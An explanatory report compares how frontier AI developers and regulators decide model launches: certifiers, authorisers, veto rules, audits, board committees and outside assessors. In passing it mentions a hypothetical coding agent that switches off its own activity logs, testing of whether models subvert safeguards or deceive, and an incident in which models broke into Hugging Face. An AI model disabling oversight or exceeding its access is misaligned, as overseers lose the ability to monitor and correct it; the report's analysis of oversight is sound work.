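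By December 2025, four other large developers (Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI) had conditions for halting a deployment, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Meta and Microsoft also had conditions for halting development, but METR didn't list any for Amazon or xAI.

How a threshold is defined affects how much is left for people to decide. Microsoft rates a dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical by comparing it with written descriptions, because it wants flexibility while assessment methods are still immature. One description refers to "meaningful uplift" for an expert trying to build a new weapon. Two reviewers could disagree about whether the same results show meaningful uplift, so whoever assigns the rating has a large influence on the launch.

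xAI relies much more on numerical benchmarks. Once the results arrive, a reviewer has less to interpret, and it would be more obvious if an executive ignored them. But the choice of benchmark and pass mark then does most of the work, and someone makes that choice well before the launch meeting.

Meta commits to stopping development if a model reaches its critical threshold and Meta can't mitigate the risk. Engineers nearly always have another mitigation to try, so this commitment depends heavily on who can declare that they have run out of options. At Amazon, the development team applies the safeguards once tests show that a model has crossed a threshold. That team knows the model best, but it would be a poor choice to certify its own safeguards.

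These rules determine when a launch has to stop but not who signs off on one, so the comparison below leaves out the four companies.

METR counted no Chinese company among the twelve that had published such a policy by December 2025. Chinese developers may have careful internal approvals, but outsiders can't compare them without a published account.

### The three arrangements compared

| Company | Who assembles the evidence | Who certifies | Who authorises | Who can reverse the decision | Are certifier and authoriser different people? |
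|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety staff, divided by subject | Safety Advisory Group, by recommendation | Chief executive or a delegate | The board | Yes, but the authoriser appoints the group and can decide without it |
| Anthropic | Internal specialists, with criticism from other staff | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and Trust in some cases | The policy names nobody; the board and Trust receive the decision | No |
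| Google DeepMind | Internal experts, with outside experts as needed | A governance body reviews safety cases; the Launch Review forum reviews launches | Launch Review forum | Google's account of the forum names nobody | Unclear, because the forum does both jobs and Google doesn't name its members |

A hypothetical case illustrates how each company could handle the same concern. Testers find that a new coding agent occasionally switches off the logs that record what it does. They need three weeks to fix the problem, but a rival plans to launch on Monday.

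At OpenAI, the advisory group could recommend waiting and the chief executive could launch anyway, but the company's records would show both decisions. At Anthropic, the officer could probably stop the launch by refusing to approve it. But if the officer gave way, the formal record would show two approvals, and the testers' objection would appear only in the internal feedback. At Google, the outcome would depend on how the forum settles disagreements.

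### What outsiders cannot see

OpenAI's employees can request a summary of the advisory group's recommendation. For major launches, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for deploying the model, with redactions where necessary, but it doesn't promise to publish the group's recommendation. An employee could therefore learn that the chief executive had overruled the group without the public finding out.

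Internal dissent and delegated decisions may also go unpublished. Anthropic's board and the Trust receive the internal criticism of a Risk Report, but the company doesn't commit to publishing it. OpenAI's chief executive may delegate a launch decision, and Appendix B doesn't require the company to announce the delegation. NASA, by comparison, published the names of the two officials who signed the Artemis II certificate.

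Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified during the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the testimony as evidence that this oversight has some force. It is encouraging that the committee used its power, but outsiders should be able to learn about such requests without a lawsuit.

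Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI searched the public documents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to find out who makes decisions about internal AI agents. They found a named role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is complete, but no named role that can withdraw that approval or pause or restrict a model, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). Someone inside each company may well hold these powers, but staff need to know whom to call when a fault appears, and outsiders can't check that they do.

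Companies have good reasons to keep full meeting records private, since the records could reveal a security flaw and reviewers may speak more freely if they know their words won't be published. But a company could still release the main facts. For example, a hypothetical system card might state that the advisory group recommended a launch to 500 customers on 3 May, and that the chief operating officer, acting for the chief executive, approved a general launch on 5 May. This would reveal nothing about how the model works, and it would encourage the chief operating officer to prepare a good explanation for approving a wider launch than the group recommended.

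### Should one executive have the last word?

Critics often object that these companies certify their own products. Ashootosh Chand, a partner at the consultancy Grant Thornton Bharat, is quoted in Business Standard's *AGI safety paradox* as seeing an inherent tension in this. Chand also considers it reasonable for developers to run their own safety tests, since they are often best placed to understand their models.

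The tension is greatest for the chief executive, who is responsible for revenue, promises to customers and the company's position against its rivals. For a flagship model, the chief executive may be the real executive sponsor, even if someone else has the title. OpenAI's chief executive chooses the certifiers, and Anthropic's is one of them. A reviewer with doubts then has to persuade someone who needs the launch, or bypass them and go to the board.

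There are also good arguments for giving one executive the last word. Making a model ready usually takes staff, computing power and money, all of which a chief executive can reallocate. OpenAI gives its leadership both the go/no-go decision and the duty to pay for safeguards, so the person who decides to delay a launch can also get the problem fixed. An advisory group can ask for more work on a monitor, but it can't move engineers from another product to do it.

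One executive can also act faster than a committee, including when caution is needed. If the chief executive learns at noon that a model due out at three has been leaking passwords, they should be able to call off the launch without first assembling the advisory group. OpenAI's rule that the group can't "filibuster" helps in that situation.

These reasons, along with clearer responsibility, support having one person authorise the launch. They don't explain why that person should also choose the certifiers, decide whether to renew their terms or judge whether the tests were good enough. OpenAI could leave the final decision with its chief executive and have someone else appoint the advisory group for longer terms. Whoever made the appointments might know less about which staff understand the tests, so the company would still need to suggest candidates. Anthropic could have its officer alone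 judge the risk assessment before both executives decide on the launch. Either chief executive could still go ahead with a model the reviewers had found unready, but would have to leave their finding on the record.

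## Arranging several approvals: sponsors, review boards and vetoes

Most launches need approval from more people than one certifier and one executive. Lawyers, security staff and the people who ran the tests may also have to sign. The company has to decide what each signature covers, whose refusal can stop the launch, and who is accountable if the model does harm.

### What each person can sign for

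Suppose a company wants to launch an agent that reads small businesses' email and pays their invoices. People in seven roles could take part in the decision, and each can vouch for something different.

| Role | Can sign for | Should leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Executive sponsor | The description of the product and its customers is accurate, and the safeguards have enough staff and money | Whether the agent is ready |
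| Technical assessors | What the tests covered, found and missed | Whether the remaining risk is worth taking |
| Security | Outsiders can't easily steal the model or take over the agent's accounts | How the agent behaves with the access it has |
| Legal | The launch complies with laws and contracts | Whether a lawful launch is also safe |
| Policy | The rules for customers cover likely misuse, and staff can enforce them | Whether the agent refuses bad requests |
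| Review board | The evidence as a whole meets the safety criteria | Whether the benefits justify the risk |
| Final decision-maker | The company accepts the remaining risk and launches | What the reviewers found |

The review board also has to look for problems that no other role is responsible for catching. Here, the assessors might have tested payments with no email connected, while the security team approved the email connection believing that the agent could only draft payments. Everyone would have signed honestly, but nobody would have tested the two features together, so a criminal could email a fake invoice and the agent might pay it.

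The sponsor should present the case for the launch because she knows the product best. If the reviewers worry that the agent could send money anywhere, she can tell them it pays only suppliers the customer has approved. She can also explain what a month's delay would cost. But she shouldn't certify that the agent is ready, and the assessors should send their report straight to the board instead of through her. Otherwise she could leave out an awkward result without lying, by deciding it wasn't important enough for a short presentation.

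The people who build a model can have the same bias. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) notes that developers often run the tests themselves during training. Because they want to launch quickly, they may play down worrying results, perhaps without realising it. Some companies have a separate team retest the model before deployment, and that team should sign as the technical assessors.

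### Five ways to combine approvals

Under all five rules below, the final decision-maker can refuse a launch and shares responsibility for approving one. The rules differ in who else has a say.

| Rule | Who else can stop a launch | Who else answers for a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Nobody | Nobody, unless the advice was careless |
| Majority vote | Enough reviewers to deny it a majority | The reviewers who voted for it |
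| Unanimous consent | Any reviewer | Every reviewer |
| Veto for named functions | Each function that holds a veto | A veto holder who overlooked a fault in its area |
| Poll by area | Each function, for reasons within its own area | The function whose area contained the fault |

OpenAI uses the first rule, advice only. This rule makes one person clearly responsible, but that person can ignore the advice or never ask for it. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an eleven-member ethics board for its AI and policing products. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine members publicly resigned (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, *How to design an AI ethics board*, 2023). Resigning in public can embarrass a company, but a reviewer can do it only once, and it leaves the company with fewer people willing to object.

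A majority vote prevents one stubborn reviewer from blocking every launch. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram, decides by a majority of the members present. That suits the board because its members all judge the same question, whereas launch reviewers have different expertise. If the head of security warns that thieves could copy the model's weights and four colleagues from other departments outvote her, the vote doesn't show whether she is right.

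Requiring unanimous consent would formally protect a lone reviewer's objection, but a reviewer who is the only one holding up a launch the afternoon before will be under great pressure to sign. The rule also invites bargaining, since a department could withhold its signature until it got something unrelated to safety.

Giving vetoes only to certain functions reduces the bargaining, and a veto is most useful when the people who have the doubts hold it. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the first version of that policy, objects that it contained no veto points. It proposes that all four groups have to approve a risky deployment, though a member could disagree without vetoing. The commentary argues that this would have prevented the Challenger launch. That is doubtful, because the shuttle's booster contractor had something close to a veto that night and its managers gave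 it up under pressure.

A company could choose the veto holders from people it already trusts to judge its safety rules. OpenAI lets its heads of safety, security, compliance and legal, among others, propose changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, though this gives them no power over a launch. The heads of safety testing and security have the strongest claim to a veto, because a fault in either area can cause irreversible harm.

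A compulsory test can partly serve the same purpose. For Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must go through before broader internal deployment. Nobody can change a test's result by arguing, although someone still chooses the pass mark and may be able to waive it.

In a poll by area, each function answers "go" or "no-go" for its own work, as in NASA's final poll before a launch. This makes it fairly clear after an accident who said what, but the poll can miss problems that span several areas. NASA allows its launch manager to appoint a person or team to assess the countdown process independently, and an AI company could similarly ask one reviewer to look at the whole system instead of a single area.

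### What three reviewers can catch

The choice of rule can greatly affect how many bad launches get through. Suppose a model has a flaw that should stop its launch, and three reviewers look for it separately. Each misses it 20% of the time.

If all three must approve, the launch goes ahead only when all three miss the flaw. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If two approvals are enough, the launch also goes ahead when exactly two miss the flaw, which happens 9.6% of the time (3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8). The total under majority voting is 10.4%.

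Reviewers also wrongly object to sound launches. If each of three reviewers independently objects to 10% of them, all three will approve a sound launch 72.9% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so requiring unanimity blocks 27.1% of sound launches. A majority vote blocks a sound launch only when at least two reviewers object, which happens 2.8% of the time.

If ten of 100 launches have the flaw, a majority vote would let about one of the ten through and block two or three sound launches. Requiring unanimity would let almost no flawed launches through but would block about 24 sound ones. The company would therefore avoid about one more bad launch but delay about 22 more sound ones. Those delays are worthwhile if the flaw could help someone make a pathogen, but not if it makes a chatbot give the wrong train times, so a company could reasonably use different rules for different levels of risk.

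These figures assume that each reviewer has separate evidence, but in practice reviewers often read the same report. Suppose the report omits the flaw 10% of the time, so no reviewer can catch it. When the report includes the flaw, each reviewer still overlooks it 20% of the time. If approval must be unanimous, a bad launch passes in the 10% of cases where the report omits the flaw and in 0.8% of the remaining 90%. The total is about 10.7%, slightly worse than a majority vote with separate evidence.

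Adding reviewers hardly helps. The table compares it with letting one of the original three reviewers run her own tests. She still misses the flaw 20% of the time, but whether she misses it no longer depends on the report.

| Arrangement, all under unanimity | Bad launches that pass | Sound launches blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers, separate evidence | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Three reviewers, one shared report | 10.7% | 27.1% |
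| Five reviewers, one shared report | 10.0% | 41.0% |
| Three reviewers, one of whom runs her own tests | 2.7% | 27.1% |

Independent evidence can matter more than extra signatures. Two extra signatures barely reduce the number of bad launches and block many more sound ones. One reviewer with her own evidence cuts bad launches by about three-quarters without blocking any more sound ones. She needs more time and computing power than someone who only signs, as well as access to the model, but only for the threats that matter most.

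The low figures also depend on all three reviewers looking for the same flaw. In a poll where each team covers its own area, perhaps only the security team is looking for a security flaw. If it misses the flaw 20% of the time, the flawed launch passes 20% of the time, however many other teams say "go", and each of those teams can still block a sound launch by mistake. A poll therefore depends on specialists being much better than their colleagues at finding faults in their own areas.

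A company could replace these invented rates with its own by planting flaws in old evidence files, giving the files to reviewers who haven't seen them, and counting how many of the flaws they find.

### Three lines of defence

Banks and many other companies organise their checks into three lines of defence. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company could do the same.

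The first line consists of the people who build and sell the product, including the sponsor. They are responsible for managing its risks, and a sponsor keeps that responsibility even when reviewers must approve her launch. The second line, which includes risk and compliance staff, helps the first and challenges its work. Most members of a launch review board would belong to this line. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the first two are doing their jobs and reports to the board of directors instead of management.

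A veto complicates this division. Schuett puts a legal team in the second line if it only advises, and in the first if it is responsible for compliance. By the same reasoning, a security chief who can veto a launch becomes part of the decision, and someone else should check how she uses that power. Schuett also advises against splitting responsibility for risk between several executives, because each can then feel less responsible. Anthropic's arrangement has some of that weakness, since two executives share the launch decision.

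In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisations followed it. It gained much of its popularity after the financial crisis of 2007–08, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. One criticism is that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Critics in finance say that second-line staff often sit too close to the people chasing profits and lack the skills to challenge them. Second-line staff may also fail to notice that they see only what the first line chooses to show them, which is the same problem as with the shared report.

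The evidence for internal audit by itself is somewhat better. One survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of units without an audit, but the survey was small and measured only perceptions. Other studies link internal audit to stronger controls and better detection of fraud. However, auditors know what fraud looks like, while a model may have a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to test for.

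### What internal audit can add to a launch

Internal auditors shouldn't become another set of launch approvers, because they would have to judge their own approvals. They can do more good by examining past launches. For example, they could take five launches from the last year and compare what the testers wrote with what the review board received. If warnings were repeatedly missing from what the board received, the directors would know that its approvals were less reliable than they seemed.

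Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance, which includes release gates and the power to override them. Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists, slow down releases and go out of date quickly. Audits of governance are cheaper and, they argue, stay valid for longer because governance seldom changes. That may be too hopeful for AI companies, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI is replacing the rules its advisory group works under.

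The frequency of audits also matters. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. At that rate, a fault in the approval process could affect three launches before an annual audit finds it. Quarterly audits would catch it sooner but would take up more of the safety staff's time.

Auditors can also fail in the same ways as other reviewers. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence them, and that few people understand both auditing and AI. In other industries, some internal auditors have sided with the managers they were meant to monitor. An audit can also delay a launch. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an auditor might have found flaws in its methods and delayed the release by more weeks or months.

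In 2024, Schuett found no sign that the leading AI developers had an internal audit function. Large technology companies had one, but he had found in an earlier paper that their auditors often neglected the risks AI posed to society.

### Appointing, paying and protecting reviewers

The simplest way to control a review board is to choose its members. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee could select the first members of an AI ethics board, and that the board could then choose their successors. This would make the board more independent, but it might keep choosing people who think alike. Members also need to be chosen carefully. In 2019, Google closed its outside advisory council on AI a week after announcing it, following protests over some members.

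Longer terms help reviewers object without worrying about reappointment. Members of Meta's Oversight Board can serve up to three three-year terms. But at an AI company, a reviewer who understood the models well when she joined may be out of date by the end of her first term, so long-serving members would need regular technical training or newer colleagues alongside them.

Reviewers also need protection from dismissal. Schuett and colleagues argue that nobody should be able to remove a board member for the substance of their decisions, and that any removal should require a special majority and a serious reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct.

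This is harder to apply to employees, because a company can sideline a reviewer without dismissing her, by moving her to another job, cutting her budget or reorganising her team. It can be hard for outsiders to tell what a reorganisation has done, as in the dispute Constantin reported over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team. A company could require its directors' approval for any such change made within a year of a reviewer's objection. This would make a poor reviewer harder to replace, and she might even object to a launch to protect her job. Directors would have to be willing to approve a transfer when there were good reasons for it.

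Pay can bias reviewers in a less obvious way. If a reviewer's bonus depends on a product launching by October, she loses money by asking for another month of tests. Her bonus should instead depend on the quality of her work, which an auditor could judge from a sample of her reviews. It should not depend on how many problems she finds, because that would give her a reason to exaggerate small ones. The company may need to offer a higher salary to make up for the lost launch bonus. Reviewers who own its shares will still gain from a successful launch.

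Outside reviewers have a similar problem, because a company that pays them can threaten to stop. Meta reduced this risk by funding a trust several years in advance to pay for its Oversight Board. The board's annual budget is about $20 million, which is a lot for a small developer. Axon paid its ethics board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, which is far cheaper but buys much less of their time.

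### Quorum, deadlines and recorded dissent

A quorum is the minimum number of members who must take part in a decision. If a review board has nine members and a quorum of five, and decides by a majority of those present, three people could approve a launch while the heads of security and safety testing are on holiday. A higher quorum would make this less likely, but requiring both heads or their deputies to attend would solve the problem more directly. This would occasionally delay a decision when neither a head nor their deputy is free.

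Schuett and colleagues note that a quorum or majority set too high can leave a board unable to act. This holds up a launch that needs the board's approval. If the board can only advise, the launch can go ahead without it, so the sponsor has little reason to help its members find a time to meet. A company should therefore state in advance that a missing answer from the board counts as "not approved".

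Reviewers also need a deadline, or they could block a launch by never finishing. OpenAI deals with this by letting its leadership decide without the advisory group. A milder solution would be to give reviewers ten working days, starting when they receive complete evidence and restarting if the product team changes the model. The sponsor then couldn't use up the review time by sending incomplete evidence. If the reviewers missed the deadline, the executive could decide, but the record would have to state that the review was unfinished.

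Ten days may still be too few for a difficult test, so reviewers should be able to ask for one extension if they name the test and how long it will take. A much longer notice period, such as the eight weeks Meta's Oversight Board gives for its in-person meetings, would not suit an AI company because it is about half the usual time between major models.

Before the board meets, each reviewer should write down her view, including whether she would stop the launch and what evidence would change her mind. For the invoice agent, a reviewer might write, "I would not launch until the agent has refused 500 fake invoices in a row." The executive then knows how to answer her objection. A year later, the company can also check which objections were right.

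Written objections can create two problems. Lawyers may worry that the objections will turn up in a lawsuit and press reviewers to soften them. Reviewers may also protect themselves by objecting to everything, and then the executive will stop reading. Asking for a plain "go" or "no-go" alongside the objections helps with the second problem, because a reviewer who answers "no-go" every time will soon have to defend it. The legal problem is harder to solve, but a company that launches without written objections may find it just as awkward to explain in court why nobody raised any.

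### Appeals and emergency decisions

A veto holder can be wrong, so a sponsor needs a way to appeal, as does a reviewer whose objection the executive has overruled. Both appeals could go to a committee of directors. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a company's directors might be able to overturn an ethics board's decision by the same voting majority that the board reached, so they would have to be unanimous to overturn a unanimous objection.

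The launch should wait while the directors consider the appeal, because a decision made after the model is public may be useless. A limit of, say, three working days would keep the delay short. The larger danger is that sponsors appeal every veto and the directors, who know less about the model, get used to siding with the sponsor. Telling staff the number of appeals and their outcomes would let them see that pattern.

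Some problems can't wait even three days. OpenAI has a fast track for when a risk of severe harm develops quickly. The advisory group reviews the report urgently, and its chair works with the company's leadership on an immediate response. That is sensible, but it depends on reaching particular people. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* goes further, proposing that each of the four groups have a "big red button" to halt things until there is time to think.

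Stopping a system should require fewer approvals than launching it. If an engineer on night duty sees the invoice agent sending money to strangers, she should be able to switch off its payments without asking anyone. She will sometimes be wrong, and thousands of businesses may then pay their suppliers late. To limit that harm, her stop could expire after 24 hours unless the review board renews it. The company could also promise not to punish her for an honest mistake.

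A launch should need approval from at least two people, even in a crisis. OpenAI already wants more than one person to approve changes to its critical infrastructure, and a launch can do at least as much damage. For example, if an unfinished model could help hospitals that are under attack, the chief executive and the head of safety testing could together approve a launch to those hospitals alone, for a week. The full board would have to review the model within that week, or the hospitals would lose access.

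## Review by directors, trustees, outside assessors and governments

Everyone who reviews a launch inside an AI company works for the chief executive. Directors, trustees, outside assessors and governments don't, so they are better placed to object when the chief executive wants to go ahead. But few of them can stop a launch. Most can only examine the evidence and comment on it, sometimes weeks after customers have started using the model.

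### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The directors with the clearest power over launches sit on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is separate from the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are employees. In September 2024, OpenAI gave the committee the power to delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns, Fortune (2024) reported. An earlier version of the committee, which included the chief executive, Sam Altman, could only make recommendations.

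Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can also review leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. The board could therefore cancel a launch that Altman had approved.

OpenAI wrote those rules before October 2025, when it restructured into a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a company the nonprofit controls, OpenAI Group. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time, although it held only 26% of the shares when the restructuring closed. The committee belongs to the Foundation's board, so investors who wanted faster launches couldn't vote its members out.

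The committee probably has five members. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined in September 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, was a member in August, when Inside Philanthropy profiled the board. The retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman are probably the other two. Both were on the committee in 2024 and were still Foundation directors in June 2026, but the announcement of Christiano's appointment mentions only him and Kolter.

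Christiano is unusually critical of the AI industry for an OpenAI board member. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, but will recuse himself there from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations.

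Kolter testified that, besides the two formal delays, the committee had often asked for more information or data before its final review, and that these requests had also delayed models. He said nobody had pushed back. Asking for data is an easier way to slow a launch than formally refusing it, because the committee doesn't have to accuse anyone of being wrong. But it leaves less of a record, and OpenAI hasn't published which models the committee delayed or why.

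### The promises to Delaware and California

OpenAI can't simply take the committee's power away again. The attorneys general of Delaware and California let the restructuring go ahead only after obtaining 20 concessions, by Not For Private Gain's count. The California Attorney General (2025) set out that state's terms in a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025, and Delaware announced its own the next day. Several of them affect launches:

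- When OpenAI Group's directors decide safety and security questions, they may consider only the company's mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee can require safeguards and can halt the release of a model.
- OpenAI Group must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs for the mission.
- Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.
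- Delaware's attorney general must receive advance notice of significant changes in governance.

The last two are in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI appears to have met the requirement for a second separate director about seven weeks before the deadline, when Christiano joined the Foundation's board and became only a non-voting observer at the company.

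The other likely committee members sit on both boards. One of them might hear at a company meeting that a model is worth billions in sales this quarter, then have to ignore that figure when the committee discusses the model's safety. The agreements require annual training for directors with two sets of duties, but a trained director would still know the figure.

Not For Private Gain, which campaigned against the restructuring, also found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. This matters more than the overlap between the boards, because part-time directors can refuse a launch but depend on the company for the information that would give them reason to. Signs of trouble appeared inside OpenAI from May 2026, two months before its models broke into Hugging Face, and nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about them. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing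 the investigation.

The campaigners want OpenAI to publish the resolution that defines the committee's authority and to explain what counts as a "safety and security" decision. Both requests seem reasonable. The committee's power to stop a launch could depend on how that term is defined if, for example, a product team argued that a model's tendency to flatter users was a matter of quality rather than safety.

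### Anthropic's board and trustees

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally make a decision before the directors learn of it. Once the two executives approve a Risk Report, they must promptly send it, with their decisions and the internal criticism, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023 as a way for people with no financial stake in the company to choose some, and eventually most, of its directors.

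Telling directors after the launch is approved still does some good, because an executive who knows the directors will read the testers' objections has a reason to answer them before approving it. But if the launch follows the day after approval, the directors can only ask for changes to a model that is already public.

The order changes when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models pose a similar danger anyway. Its board and the Trust must then both explicitly approve the Risk Report.

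A developer may argue that holding back a dangerous model would change little while rivals are selling equally dangerous ones. It makes sense to require more approvals for a launch justified this way, because every developer can make the same argument at once. If three companies with equally dangerous models all rely on it, all three launch, and each can say that it added almost nothing to the risk. Executives who would lose customers by waiting shouldn't be the only people to judge that reasoning.

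The rule has a gap because the board and the Trust approve Risk Reports rather than individual launches. If a model comes out between reports, they may not review it before its release.

Since April 2026, the trustees have also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy after consulting the Trust, so executives could not relax a rule before a difficult launch without the directors' agreement. OpenAI's committee has a weaker role in changes to the company's Frontier Governance Framework, since OpenAI presents material updates to the committee "for oversight".

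### When Anthropic must bring in outside reviewers

Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether its conclusions are right. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted, so the executives can't prevent a review by insisting that the redactions are minor.

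The reviewers receive the report with almost nothing removed. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may write what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them, as long as they protect confidential information.

These comments can still arrive too late to inform a launch decision. Suppose the board and the Trust receive a report on 1 February. The reviewers must have it by 8 February, and Anthropic asks for their comments by 10 March. If the company launches a model on 15 February, customers will have used it for more than three weeks before the public reads an outside opinion. Anthropic says it will try to have reviewers finish before the directors and trustees consider the report, and that it may later require this.

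On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. Five days earlier, METR, which had seen internal data, had estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated the acceleration.

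Meeting the threshold didn't by itself trigger a review or stop any launch. Under Anthropic's policy, either observed or expected acceleration can count, and the company said it had relied on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. It could therefore argue that none of the models in its next Risk Report, due by February 2027, is "highly capable" yet. That would be a narrow reading, since METR had already measured faster progress. The second condition may well apply too, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up.

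Anthropic also makes two other promises about highly capable models. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic must match their protections or wait. Neither promise helps much in the more likely case, where several companies are close together in capability and at least one is careless.

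Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models that month, but the external review rule didn't require it.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI, after Anthropic made a similar pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it gets |
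|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people inside OpenAI for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of saved models, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, including at least one that only staff use |
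| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Access to internal models and systems, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

None of the published terms gives an assessor a vote on a launch or a right to delay one. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the closest arrangement, in which the Safety and Security Committee will receive an unredacted version of the findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access directly to the committee. If Transluce found that OpenAI's test for deception missed obvious lies, it could not delay the next model itself, but it could report the problem to directors who have the power to do so.

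Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, including any model still waiting for a launch decision, so the public might never hear about those results. OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from the report.

Apollo plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement.

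These terms are better than those for some earlier work. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published account, so readers couldn't know what a more critical draft might have said. Under the new agreements, Apollo and Transluce can at least tell readers when missing information weakens a conclusion.

Critics say this is much less than Altman promised, and Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve members of the research teams and choose which of its staff they speak to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none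 of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

The limits on conversations may do the most damage. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. An unlisted employee worried about a rushed launch therefore couldn't discuss it with them without OpenAI's involvement. Assessors most need to meet staff like the two people who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in, but those two might not have been on an approved list.

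*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, raises the further objection that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An assessor could find that OpenAI's tests are excellent without learning that an executive had ignored them. A follow-up by Transluce, planned for early 2027, should help a little, since OpenAI intends to explain how test results inform its release decisions.

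OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, though there were none in September either, when Altman made the promise. It also says that it expects to deepen the arrangements and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Some restrictions are easy to defend, because Slack messages contain private matters and trade secrets as well as evidence.

Time could matter as much as access for outside assessors. According to Mother Jones, three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site in total, and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

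### The EU's two measures

European rules come closest to separating readiness from permission in law. The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers one way to meet them. A company that declines to sign the Code must show that it meets the duties by other means.

Measure 4.1 covers the finding on risk, which the Code calls the risk acceptance determination. For each severe risk, the company sets criteria in advance, usually as measurable tiers of capability, with at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. It then applies the criteria with a safety margin to allow for things such as abilities its tests missed. Finally, it determines whether the risks are acceptable, both individually and together.

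Under Measure 4.2, the company may continue to develop, market or use the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it hasn't, it must take steps such as restricting the model, withholding it or adding safeguards, and then assess the risks again.

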